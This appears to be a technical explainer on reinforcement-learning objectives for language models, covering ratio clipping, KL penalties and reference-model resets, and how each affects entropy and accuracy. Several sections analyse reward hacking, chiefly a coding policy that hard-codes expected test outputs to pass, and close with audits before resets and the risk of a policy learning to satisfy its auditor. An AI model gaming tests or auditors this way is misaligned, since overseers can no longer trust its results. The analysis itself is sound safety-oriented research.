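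Evidence on language mixing is weaker. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same score whether or not the reasoning switches languages, so the reward doesn't discourage switching. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which often mixed languages in its reasoning after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. But DeepSeek used GRPO with a KL loss, so this case doesn't show that removing the penalty causes mixing. If anything, it suggests that a weak penalty may not prevent it.

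Garbled text can also come from unstable training. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, reports nonsensical and repetitive outputs during training without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 made the reward level off early. Aggressively limiting the size of each gradient stabilised training instead, although that limit, like the clip, contains no reference to M0.

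## Raising the upper clip bound

DAPO drops the KL penalty as unnecessary for reasoning models and also loosens the clip, the main limit on policy movement remaining in the objective. Its rule, clip-higher, raises the upper bound on a token's probability ratio from the usual 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8.

### Why DAPO widened only one side

The team introduced clip-higher to counter entropy collapse. In their first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

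*DAPO* traces the collapse to the upper bound, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With a bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The bound has no effect on tokens above about 0.83, because 1.2 times their probability is more than 1, so a token at 0.9 can rise to 0.999. In training, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this account.

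With an upper bound of 1.28, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch. That gain is tiny, so any large effect has to build up over many batches. The team left the lower bound unchanged because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the model would then stop sampling them.

The accuracy gain from clip-higher was modest. The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30% to 50%. Clip-higher, the second change, raised it from 36% to 38%. The last change, dynamic sampling, discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and it brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. A different order might have divided the gains differently, because dynamic sampling depends on groups with both correct and wrong responses, and clip-higher helps to maintain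 that mix. Clip-higher had a clearer effect on entropy, which collapsed without it and stayed well above zero with it.

### How much faster a rare token can grow

The table shows how fast a token's probability can grow under each upper bound if every batch raises it to the limit. NVIDIA's prolonged-training recipe uses the bound of 1.4. The last column gives the largest KL divergence from the behaviour policy if the probability ratio of every token in the vocabulary stayed between 0.8 and the upper bound. Clipping does not ensure that the ratios stay in this range.

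| Upper bound | Batches from 0.01 to 0.95 | Batches from 0.000001 to 0.95 | Batches to grow 22,000-fold | Largest KL per token in one batch (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 | 76 | 55 | 0.020 |
| 1.28 | 19 | 56 | 41 | 0.028 |
| 1.4 | 14 | 41 | 30 | 0.038 |

At the optimum of a KL penalty with β = 0.1, one response's probability can rise relative to another's by a factor of at most 22,000. All three clip bounds let a single token's probability grow by more than that early in a run of several hundred batches. Raising the bound from 1.2 to 1.4 nearly halves the time this takes and nearly doubles the divergence that a perfect clip would allow in each batch.

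These are speed limits, so the higher bound matters most for tokens that the reward favours strongly and that start out rare.

### Each bound pushes entropy a different way

DAPO's explanation assumes that the upper bound holds back useful, exploratory tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping changes entropy even when the reward carries no information. In that paper, "clip-high" means clipping at the upper bound, so DAPO's clip-higher, which raises that bound, weakens the effect of clip-high.

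Their analysis gives every context its own adjustable scores and approximates the change in entropy after one small step. That change has three parts: one from the reward, one from clipping at the lower bound and one from clipping at the upper bound. If rewards are random and advantages are symmetric around zero, the part from the reward vanishes. For one common type of update, the natural policy gradient, the rest is proportional to

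$$p\,\big(S_{\text{low}} - H\big) \;-\; q\,\big(S_{\text{high}} - H\big)$$

Here p is the probability that the current policy generates a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower bound, and q is the probability that it generates one whose ratio has risen above the upper bound. S is the average surprise of those tokens, where a token's surprise is the negative log of its probability. H is the entropy, the average surprise of all tokens. If clipped tokens are rarer than average, both brackets are positive, so clipping at the lower bound raises entropy and clipping at the upper bound lowers it.

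Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. The upper bound removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens that have already risen but leaves the downward ones, so probability drifts towards common tokens and entropy falls. The lower bound removes downward pushes on rare tokens that have already fallen, so entropy rises.

Park and colleagues therefore have to show that clipped tokens are rare. They assume that one token, the head, has nearly all the probability. The head can't pass the upper bound because its probability would have to exceed 1, and a small step can't take it below the lower bound because too much probability would have to move. Only the other tokens can hit either bound. If the head has a probability of 0.96 and two alternatives have 0.02 each, the entropy is 0.20 nats, while each alternative has a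 surprise of 3.9 nats.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the theorem for ordinary policy gradients assumes a head probability of at least 98.6%, even for very small steps. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics, the head probability was at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but not those where the model's distribution is less concentrated, which is where exploration mainly happens.

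In one of their experiments, they took a model, its optimiser state and a batch with true rewards, made one shared update, and then made the second update in four ways: with both clip bounds, with only the lower bound, with only the upper bound, and with neither. Adding the lower bound raised average entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, while adding the upper bound lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. The upper bound's effect was two to three times as large, which explains why the usual symmetric clip reduces entropy overall.

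Park and colleagues saw the same effect in longer runs, where models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families all lost entropy when trained on random rewards with a symmetric clip. The entropy of a Qwen model with untrained random weights hardly changed, as the theory predicts for a model whose next-token probabilities are almost uniform. Both effects of clipping were still visible with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, so the choice of bounds also matters in recipes that keep the penalty.

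DAPO's result follows from the theorem. Raising the upper bound leaves fewer tokens above it, so q falls and clipping at that bound reduces entropy less. The theorem also supports the decision not to widen the lower bound, since that would weaken the clipping that raises entropy. But if the bounds affect entropy even when rewards are random, higher entropy is not evidence that the model is exploring better solutions.

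### More entropy, with and without better results

Clip-higher removes only one cause of entropy collapse. True rewards reduce entropy even without clipping, because training suppresses the responses that fail. In Park and colleagues' experiments, removing the upper clip made entropy rise under random rewards but only slowed its fall under true rewards.

To see whether the extra variety was useful, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's mathematics problems three times with each of three clipping rules. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with standard deviations across runs.

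| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on both sides | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No upper clip | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
| No lower clip | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper clip let the model solve more problems at least once but did not make it more likely to solve a problem in one attempt. On AIME 2024 alone, average accuracy varied by 1.3 points between runs with identical settings, so DAPO's two-point gain from clip-higher could be partly noise.

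In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's team tested both bounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. An upper bound of 1.4 reduced entropy collapse and gave the best validation scores. Tightening the lower bound from a distance of 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy, as the theorem predicts, but gave worse results. The team argues that a tight lower bound stops training from suppressing bad tokens, so the model keeps sampling them. On a 3-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues found that entropy exploded at a lower distance of 0.1 under all three upper bounds they tried, but not at 0.15.

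In NVIDIA's experiments, clip-higher, a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 and an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed entropy collapse compared with plain GRPO. The final recipe uses clip-higher alongside the KL penalty rather than in place of it. NVIDIA kept the penalty because its run started from a capable checkpoint rather than a base model, and it credits the penalty with preventing runaway divergence from the reference model, which clip-higher has no term to prevent.

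### Losses that keep the gradient of clipped tokens

Some tokens will reach a fixed upper bound however high it is. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that even under clip-higher, tokens at positions where the model is uncertain often hit the bound.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, met this problem while training its M1 reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to bring out long reasoning, and that controlled tests pointed to the clip as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often open a new line of reasoning, were rare in the base model. Their ratios jumped after the first update on a batch, and the clip then excluded them from later updates on that batch. Raising the upper bound as DAPO does worked less well with the company's 16 rounds of updates per batch.

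MiniMax's solution was CISPO, the loss that later served for the Nemotron adapter runs. The trainer caps each token's ratio, treats the result as a fixed number and uses it to weight the token's gradient:

$$\min(r,\ 1+\varepsilon)\; A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

In M1's training, the weight had a cap but no effective lower bound. A token whose weight exceeds the cap therefore still contributes a gradient in the direction set by its advantage, but with its weight limited to the cap.

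*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces gradient-preserving clipping, which restores the gradient for tokens beyond either clip bound. A token whose probability ratio has risen past the upper bound keeps a weight equal to that bound, and one whose ratio has fallen past the lower bound keeps a weight of 0.8. The table compares the weights by which the three rules multiply the advantage, all with an upper value of 1.28.

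| Advantage | Ratio | Clip-higher | CISPO | Gradient-preserving clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| positive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| negative | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both newer rules limit how much a token can contribute to one update, but they don't limit the total change in its probability. A token's probability can still rise from 0.01 to 0.5 within a batch if enough updates favour it, so the batch counts given earlier for clip-higher don't apply. The change is limited only by the learning rate, the number of updates per batch and any cap on the size of the whole gradient.

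CISPO also weakens PPO's correction of tokens that have a negative advantage but have become more likely. If such a token's probability has risen tenfold, PPO pushes it down with a weight of 10, while CISPO with a cap of 1.28 uses a weight of 1.28. Gradient-preserving clipping keeps the full weight in that case, but it also continues to push down tokens whose probability has already fallen below the lower clip bound. By Park and colleagues' analysis, this should reduce entropy because it removes the effect of the lower clip.

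CISPO and gradient-preserving clipping have both outperformed clip-higher in experiments. When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's data, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. In Su and colleagues' runs, which began from a model fine-tuned on long reasoning, gradient-preserving clipping beat both clip-higher and CISPO on mathematics and code. Su and colleagues attribute its lead over CISPO partly to more cautious updates for positive advantages. But if the two losses share an upper cap and CISPO has no lower bound, they are identical for positive advantages, so any difference must come from negative advantages.

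CISPO remains in use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same loss with its lower bound set to zero. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best eventual performance of the reinforcement-learning algorithms developed for language models over the preceding year. This seems to conflict with the collapse that Qi and colleagues saw with CISPO, but a loss with no stopping point may depend heavily on settings such as the number of updates per batch.

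Su and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, but they added a supervised loss, with a weight of 0.1, on the correct responses in each batch. They call this loss an anchor and believe it helps reduce reward hacking. After 100 steps, it had raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.4% on AIME 2024 and from 68.0% to 70.4% on AIME 2025. However, it does not anchor the model to M0, because the current run produces the responses used in the loss. If the verifier accepts a hack, the loss makes that hack more likely.

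### Clipping the whole response

The clip can also apply to an entire response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the token is the wrong unit, because the reward belongs to the response as a whole and a ratio based on one sampled token is mostly noise. Their method, GSPO, which Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, computes one ratio for each response:

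$$s = \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \right)^{1/T}$$

μ is the behaviour policy and T is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If s passes a bound in the direction that the advantage favours, the trainer drops the gradient of the whole response. Otherwise every token gets the same weight, s.

GSPO's clip bounds are far narrower than GRPO's, at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, because a ratio averaged over thousands of tokens changes very little. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster from the same amount of computation. It also worked better with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the chosen subnetworks changed after each update, which made the token ratios vary widely. GSPO trained without the workaround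 GRPO needed, which was to replay the old choices of subnetworks.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that keeps the clip but drops the weight s. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clip. This overlap is almost inevitable with bounds as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', because nearly every unclipped weight is close to 1.

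GSPO limits the change in a whole response's probability much more tightly than a token-level clip does, though the limit loosens as responses get longer. At GSPO's upper bound, a 1,000-token response can become 1.49 times as likely in one batch, and a 10,000-token response can become 55 times as likely. With a token-level upper bound of 1.28, the 1,000-token response would become about 10¹⁰⁷ times as likely if every token reached the bound.

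GSPO's limit on any single token is much looser. In a response of 10,000 tokens, one token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.55 in a single batch if the other tokens' probabilities don't change. The same rise would take 17 batches under a token-level bound of 1.28. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, without being able to distinguish its parts. A reward hack often depends on a few tokens, such as those that begin a special case for a known test, so an average over the response is a poor way to detect it.

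Like the token-level clip, GSPO measures distance from the behaviour policy, and its limit resets with each batch. About 25 batches at the upper bound can make a 1,000-token response 22,000 times more likely. Zheng and colleagues omit the KL term from their formulas for brevity, so the method still allows a KL penalty. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses GSPO at every stage because it finds token-level ratios unstable over long interactions.

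### Rare steps and rare hacks

Suppose a coding model assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of two tokens. One begins a correct algorithm that the model seldom tries, and the other begins a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Both programs pass, so both tokens get the same advantage and have the same clip bound, and clip-higher lets their probabilities rise faster by the same amount. CISPO, gradient-preserving clipping and GSPO also don't distinguish between them, because they use only rewards and probability ratios.

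Clip-higher can speed up a rare hack more than a common correct solution, because the clip rarely holds back the common solution. A hack that starts at a probability of 0.001 and grows as fast as the clip allows reaches 0.006 after ten batches with an upper bound of 1.2, 0.012 with 1.28 and 0.029 with 1.4. The symmetric clip slowed rare hacks, although it was never meant to guard against them.

DAPO's training setup left little opportunity for reward hacking. The team rewrote its 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can check without parsing errors. A wrong argument earns a reward only if it happens to reach the right number. Later users of these methods had weaker checks. MiniMax trained M1 without a KL penalty and used reward models to score responses to 25,000 of the prompts. Su and colleagues dropped code problems with fewer than 16 tests because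 wrong programs pass small test sets more easily. This precaution improves the verifier and doesn't depend on the clip.

These comparisons measured entropy and accuracy on mathematics and code but not reward hacking, so they can't show whether a looser clip increased it.

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between the two programs either, but it penalizes rarity under M0 for as long as training lasts. At β = 0.1, a response whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.46 each time the model writes it. For a response that has risen to 0.95 from one in a million, the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1 for passing. Under clip-higher, the rarer response needs at least 37 more batches than the other to reach 0.95, but it incurs no penalty after that.

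## Resetting the reference model

A recipe with reference resets keeps a KL penalty, unlike clip-higher, but from time to time replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero, so the policy is no longer penalized for its earlier drift. NVIDIA's prolonged-training recipe, ProRL, relies on such resets.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA's team started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in its tests of the clip bounds. It trained the model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.0001, the lower clip bound to 0.2 and the upper to 0.4, and made four gradient updates on each batch.

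*Scaling Up RL* resets the reference model because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which is surprising for a term with such a small coefficient. One possible reason is that the advantages in a group sum to zero, which keeps the reward part of the loss close to zero, so almost any KL term is large by comparison. The non-negative KL estimator can also produce huge values. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy samples it at a probability of 0.00001, the estimate is about 50,000. Multiplied by β = 0.0001, that is 5, while the largest possible advantage in a group of 16 responses is 3.9.

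The team decided by hand when to reset. It monitored validation scores, and when they fell sharply or stopped improving, it copied a recent version of the policy into the reference model and cleared the state of the optimiser, AdamW. That state includes running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, so clearing it discards momentum from an unstable phase. This might steady a run even if the reference model stayed the same.

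| Run | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first four types of problem, responses of up to about 8,000 tokens | scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | reference and optimiser reset, same settings | scores rose again |
| 3 | instruction-following problems added | responses suddenly grew longer, with repeated answers and no proper ending |
| 4 and 5 | reward penalty for responses that don't end properly | responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
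| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two resets | scores and response length rose |
| 8 | responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, 16 per prompt | small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The best evidence for resets comes from the end of Run 1. When the team extended that run without a reset, the validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. The team also used resets to restart progress when it stalled and the KL from the reference spiked. But the resets also cleared the optimiser, and the later ones coincided with other changes, so the effect of resetting the reference alone is unknown. The endless responses in Run 3, which the KL penalty didn't prevent, needed a different remedy, and the team corrected them by changing the reward.

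Over the eight runs, the model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model didn't put its answers in the form the checker expected. NVIDIA had no run of the same length with a fixed reference, so these gains don't show how much the resets contributed. The validation set also included parts of the final benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and Codeforces, so the choice of when to reset may have favoured those scores.

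DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B with β set to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each batch of samples lasted for 16 steps, so each reference lasted for 25 batches. In the earlier clipping example, the token's probability needed the same number of batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.95.

### How the pull toward the starting model fades

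Ackermann and colleagues work out what repeated resets do to the best policy. With a fixed reference, the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by e^{R/β} and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training reaches that optimum and the trainer makes it the new reference. The next round then multiplies by the same factor again, and after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \rho(y)\, \underbrace{e^{R(y)/\beta} \cdots e^{R(y)/\beta}}_{k \text{ times}} = \rho(y)\, e^{R(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

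where ρ is the distribution of M0, the starting model. This is the optimum of a single run with M0 as the reference and a coefficient of β/k. Each reset therefore weakens M0's influence on the final policy, even though β stays the same.

Suppose M0 hacks with probability 0.001, a hack earns one unit more reward than any other response, and β is 0.5. Then each round multiplies the odds of a hack by e², or about 7.4.

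| Round | Hack probability | Equivalent β in a single run | KL from the round's own reference (nats) | KL from M0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.1 | 0.16 | 6.4 |

A developer who records only the KL from the current reference at the end of each round never sees a value above 0.5 nats. The value falls in the last round, when the policy uses the hack in almost all of its outputs. The penalty in that round is 0.08. If M0 were still the reference, the penalty for the same policy would be 3.2, more than three times the reward from the hack.

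The limit on total drift also no longer holds when the reference is reset. If M0 stays the reference, a reward gain of 0.96 at β = 0.5 permits at most 1.9 nats of KL from M0. With resets, the KL from M0 reaches 6.4 nats, although the five KLs between successive references add up to 0.97 nats, because the KL from M0 can exceed the sum of the steps.

In theory, one protection survives any number of rounds: responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in M0. This holds only if every round reaches its exact optimum. If a round ends anywhere else, the new reference preserves whatever proportions training has produced by then.

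Dividing β by the number of rounds barely changed NVIDIA's optimum, because at β = 0.0001 even a single run allows the probability of one response relative to another to grow by a factor of up to e^{10,000}. The resets mattered more during training, because each one removed the penalty's pull toward the earlier reference model. In the Skywork team's run, that kind of pull reversed accumulated drift.

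The table's figures also hold only if the penalty has its correct gradient. GRPO's usual penalty, which NVIDIA also used, has the gradient of the forward KL instead. With that gradient, the optimal hack probability in the same example would be 50% after one round and 81% after two.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If the equivalence held in practice, resets would only be an indirect way of lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and judged the results with the large one. They made only one update per batch, so ratio clipping had no effect, and they normally reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of the policies' summaries that the large model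 preferred to those in the dataset.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets made three of the four models much better and Qwen2.5 1.5B slightly worse. With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one, so the exact size of each gain may not be reliable.

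Weakening the penalty without resets didn't produce the same benefit. For Pythia 1B, a run at β = 0.06 without resets and a run at β = 0.3 with them had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, roughly as the equivalence predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No constant β matched the reset runs. Keeping M0 as the reference and dividing β by the round number clearly improved on a constant β but still fell short of resets.

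The schedule is an especially informative comparison. If every earlier round has reached its optimum, the reset objective in round i is a multiple of the schedule's objective plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{i-1}) = i\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{i}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho)\right) + \text{constant}$$

The two objectives then have the same optimum, and their gradients point the same way everywhere. Any difference in true reward must come from something the equivalence leaves out, most likely that real rounds end before reaching their optimum. A reset saves the policy that training actually reached as the new reference, and that policy may be better than the exact optimum under a flawed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the full-strength penalty keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous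 round.

The advantage mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and also judged the final responses. The figures are again win rates in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No KL penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
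| KL penalty, resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |

Resets performed slightly better at the smallest size and worse at the other two. Explicit gradient regularisation, the paper's main proposal, outperformed both methods at every size. The weaker result for resets may be partly due to short runs. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at an interval of 200.

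The team repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different starting policies and reward models. Resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, while the fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, so the averages are almost equal. Resets scored higher only in the third case, which had the most accurate reward model. This pattern is discouraging because a safeguard against reward model mistakes should help most when the reward model is poor, but three cases are too few to establish the pattern.

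### The explanation from flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they lead training to flatter optima, where small changes to the model's parameters reduce the reward less. To measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, they perturbed the parameters of Pythia 1B at random 32 times and recorded the largest drop in reward.

After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model made fewer errors on the policy's summaries. The next round therefore began in a region where the reward model was more accurate. Longer intervals between resets generally gave better results, which fits this account, though an interval of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use. If the account is right, resetting as soon as the reward stalls is probably too early,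 because the useful flattening happens afterwards.

Their theoretical argument concerns pairs of similar responses. Near a sharp optimum, the reward model may give two such responses very different scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a large gap in scores must be a mistake. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses are within a distance δ of each other but have scores more than K apart, and let L be the fastest rate at which true quality can change. The reward model's loss then exceeds that of a perfect one by at least

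$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

provided K is greater than Lδ. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013 nats. Flattening the optimum lowers P and so removes this source of error.

The reward model may be wrong in the same way across a whole region, so the bound doesn't show that it is accurate at a flat optimum. The link between flat parameters and similar scores also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that favouring flat regions could even cause reward hacking if the reward model has a flat but incorrect optimum.

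A faulty test suite can easily have such an optimum. If a policy always passes by hard-coding the expected outputs, all its responses earn the same reward and the reward gradient is zero. The policy looks ideal by this measure, although it has learned nothing about the task. The TL;DR results are therefore better evidence for resets with a learned reward model than with a verifier.

### Other references that move

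Researchers had also tried moving references outside reinforcement learning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO needs no reward model and no new samples, but it does need a reference. For each pair it computes a margin, which is β times the difference between two log ratios:

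$$m = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)} \right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and ρ the reference model. The pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero and 0.05 when it is 3. Copying the policy into the reference returns every margin to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing to the gradient do so again.

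TR-DPO has a hard and a soft version. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. The soft version updates the reference at every step to a weighted average of the policy's parameters and the reference's own. With a weight of 0.6 on the policy, the share of the initial reference, M0, falls to 1% after five steps. The reference is then almost a copy of the current policy, and the pull toward M0 is gone almost as soon as training begins.

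Hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. On a dialogue task, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the KL from the original fine-tuned model. TR-DPO moved further from that model than DPO did, but GPT-4 rated its responses higher than DPO's at the same large distance. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not match those ratings. These results show that distance from the original model is a poor measure of quality by itself, but they don't show that the extra distance is safe, because GPT-4's ratings are also a proxy.

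The gains didn't fully carry over to Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation task, where TR-DPO beat DPO by one to two points with the Qwen models but lost by up to 1.4 points with the Pythia models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help DPO less because it has no reward model, and so no sharp optima to avoid.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning method called Regularized Policy Gradient. The trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy after a set number of updates, or when a moving average of the KL per token exceeds a target. In early RLHF, the controller raised the penalty coefficient β when the KL was too high, to pull the policy back toward the reference. Resetting the reference instead brings the KL to zero without changing the policy.

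In this method, the reference is the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that generated the samples. The trainer can store that policy's probabilities with the samples instead of keeping a second model in memory. But the penalty then measures distance from the behaviour policy, as the clip does. Frequent resets therefore make the penalty act as a trust region around a recent policy, and longer intervals between resets do more to keep the policy close to a fixed reference.

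With β = 0.0001, one version of the method reached 52% on AIME 2025 at its best point in training, compared with 47% for DAPO. The moving reference may not be the reason for the gain. Zhang and colleagues report that performance recovered in a separate comparison without reference updates, with longer responses and much lower entropy.

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the trainer keeps a running average of the policy's parameters. At set intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and then restarts the average from M0. If the average keeps 99.5% of its old value at each step, M0 still makes up 37% of it after 200 steps. Each reset therefore moves the parameters back toward M0, whereas a reference reset keeps all the drift since the last one. M0 continues to influence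 the policy throughout training, although moving the parameters partway back doesn't guarantee that behaviour will move back proportionally.

### When the policy already hacks

A reset is most dangerous once a hack has become common. On the earlier prompt, M0 is correct about half the time and hacks with probability 0.001. Suppose training brings the policy to 45% correct answers, 45% hacks and 10% rejected responses, and the trainer then resets the reference to this policy. The table gives the hack probability of the best policy at β = 0.5 before and after the developer fixes the verifier to reject the hack.

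| Reference model | Verifier accepts the hack | Verifier rejects the hack |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Policy at the time of the reset | 49% | 12% |

With M0 as the reference, the KL penalty discourages the hack even while the verifier rewards it. After the reset, the penalty no longer favors correct answers over hacks. Once the verifier is repaired, the penalty works against removing the hack, so one response in eight is still a hack at the optimum of the repaired reward with the penalty included.

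At NVIDIA's much smaller β, the repaired reward would easily outweigh the penalty and eliminate the hack. Because the penalty is so weak, keeping M0 as the reference would also have given little protection. Resets therefore remove the most protection in recipes where β is large enough to provide some.

The timing of resets can make matters worse. A policy that has begun to exploit the training verifier may well do worse on held-out problems, and falling validation scores were one of NVIDIA's signals for a reset. If the new reference is the policy after the fall, the penalty no longer opposes the change that lowered the scores. A developer could instead resume training from a checkpoint saved before the fall. Restoring the old policy would undo the recent damage, but it doesn't require a new reference. NVIDIA didn't establish why its Codeforces score fell, so the fall isn't evidence of hacking.

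The successful TL;DR runs started with a strong penalty, which avoided the danger of resetting to a policy that already hacks the reward model. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them. At the first reset, a policy trained under the stronger penalty should still be fairly close to M0, where the reward model is most reliable. The team didn't test resetting to a policy that already hacks.

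### Making a reset depend on an outside check

A developer could check the policy for reward hacking before making it the new reference. At the end of each round, people or a grader more reliable than the verifier would examine a sample of the responses that the verifier accepted. If the sample contained no hacks, the developer would reset the reference to the current policy. Otherwise, the developer would keep the old reference or return to an earlier policy.

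In the five-round example, suppose an audit covers 100 randomly chosen responses and recognises every hack among them. The audit has a 52% chance of finding a hack after the first round, when 0.7% of responses are hacks, and a 99.5% chance after the second, when 5% are. If the first reset goes ahead but the second is blocked because the audit finds a hack, the reference remains the policy from round one. Further training at β = 0.5 then keeps the hack rate at about 5%, rather than the rate rising to 96%. Making M0 the reference again would lower the optimum to 0.7%.

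Such a check supplies outside evidence about correctness, which Moya and colleagues prove is necessary for any guarantee of selective control. But an audit at each reset is still coarse, because it gives one decision per round and the penalty limits both improvements and hacks between audits.

The check also has to be independent of the flaw. Validation scores can reveal a general loss of skill, but a program that exploits weak tests may also pass weak validation tests. Hidden tests written by someone else, or a careful reading of the programs, would be more informative. A developer should also avoid training on the audit's results, since the policy could learn to satisfy the auditor.

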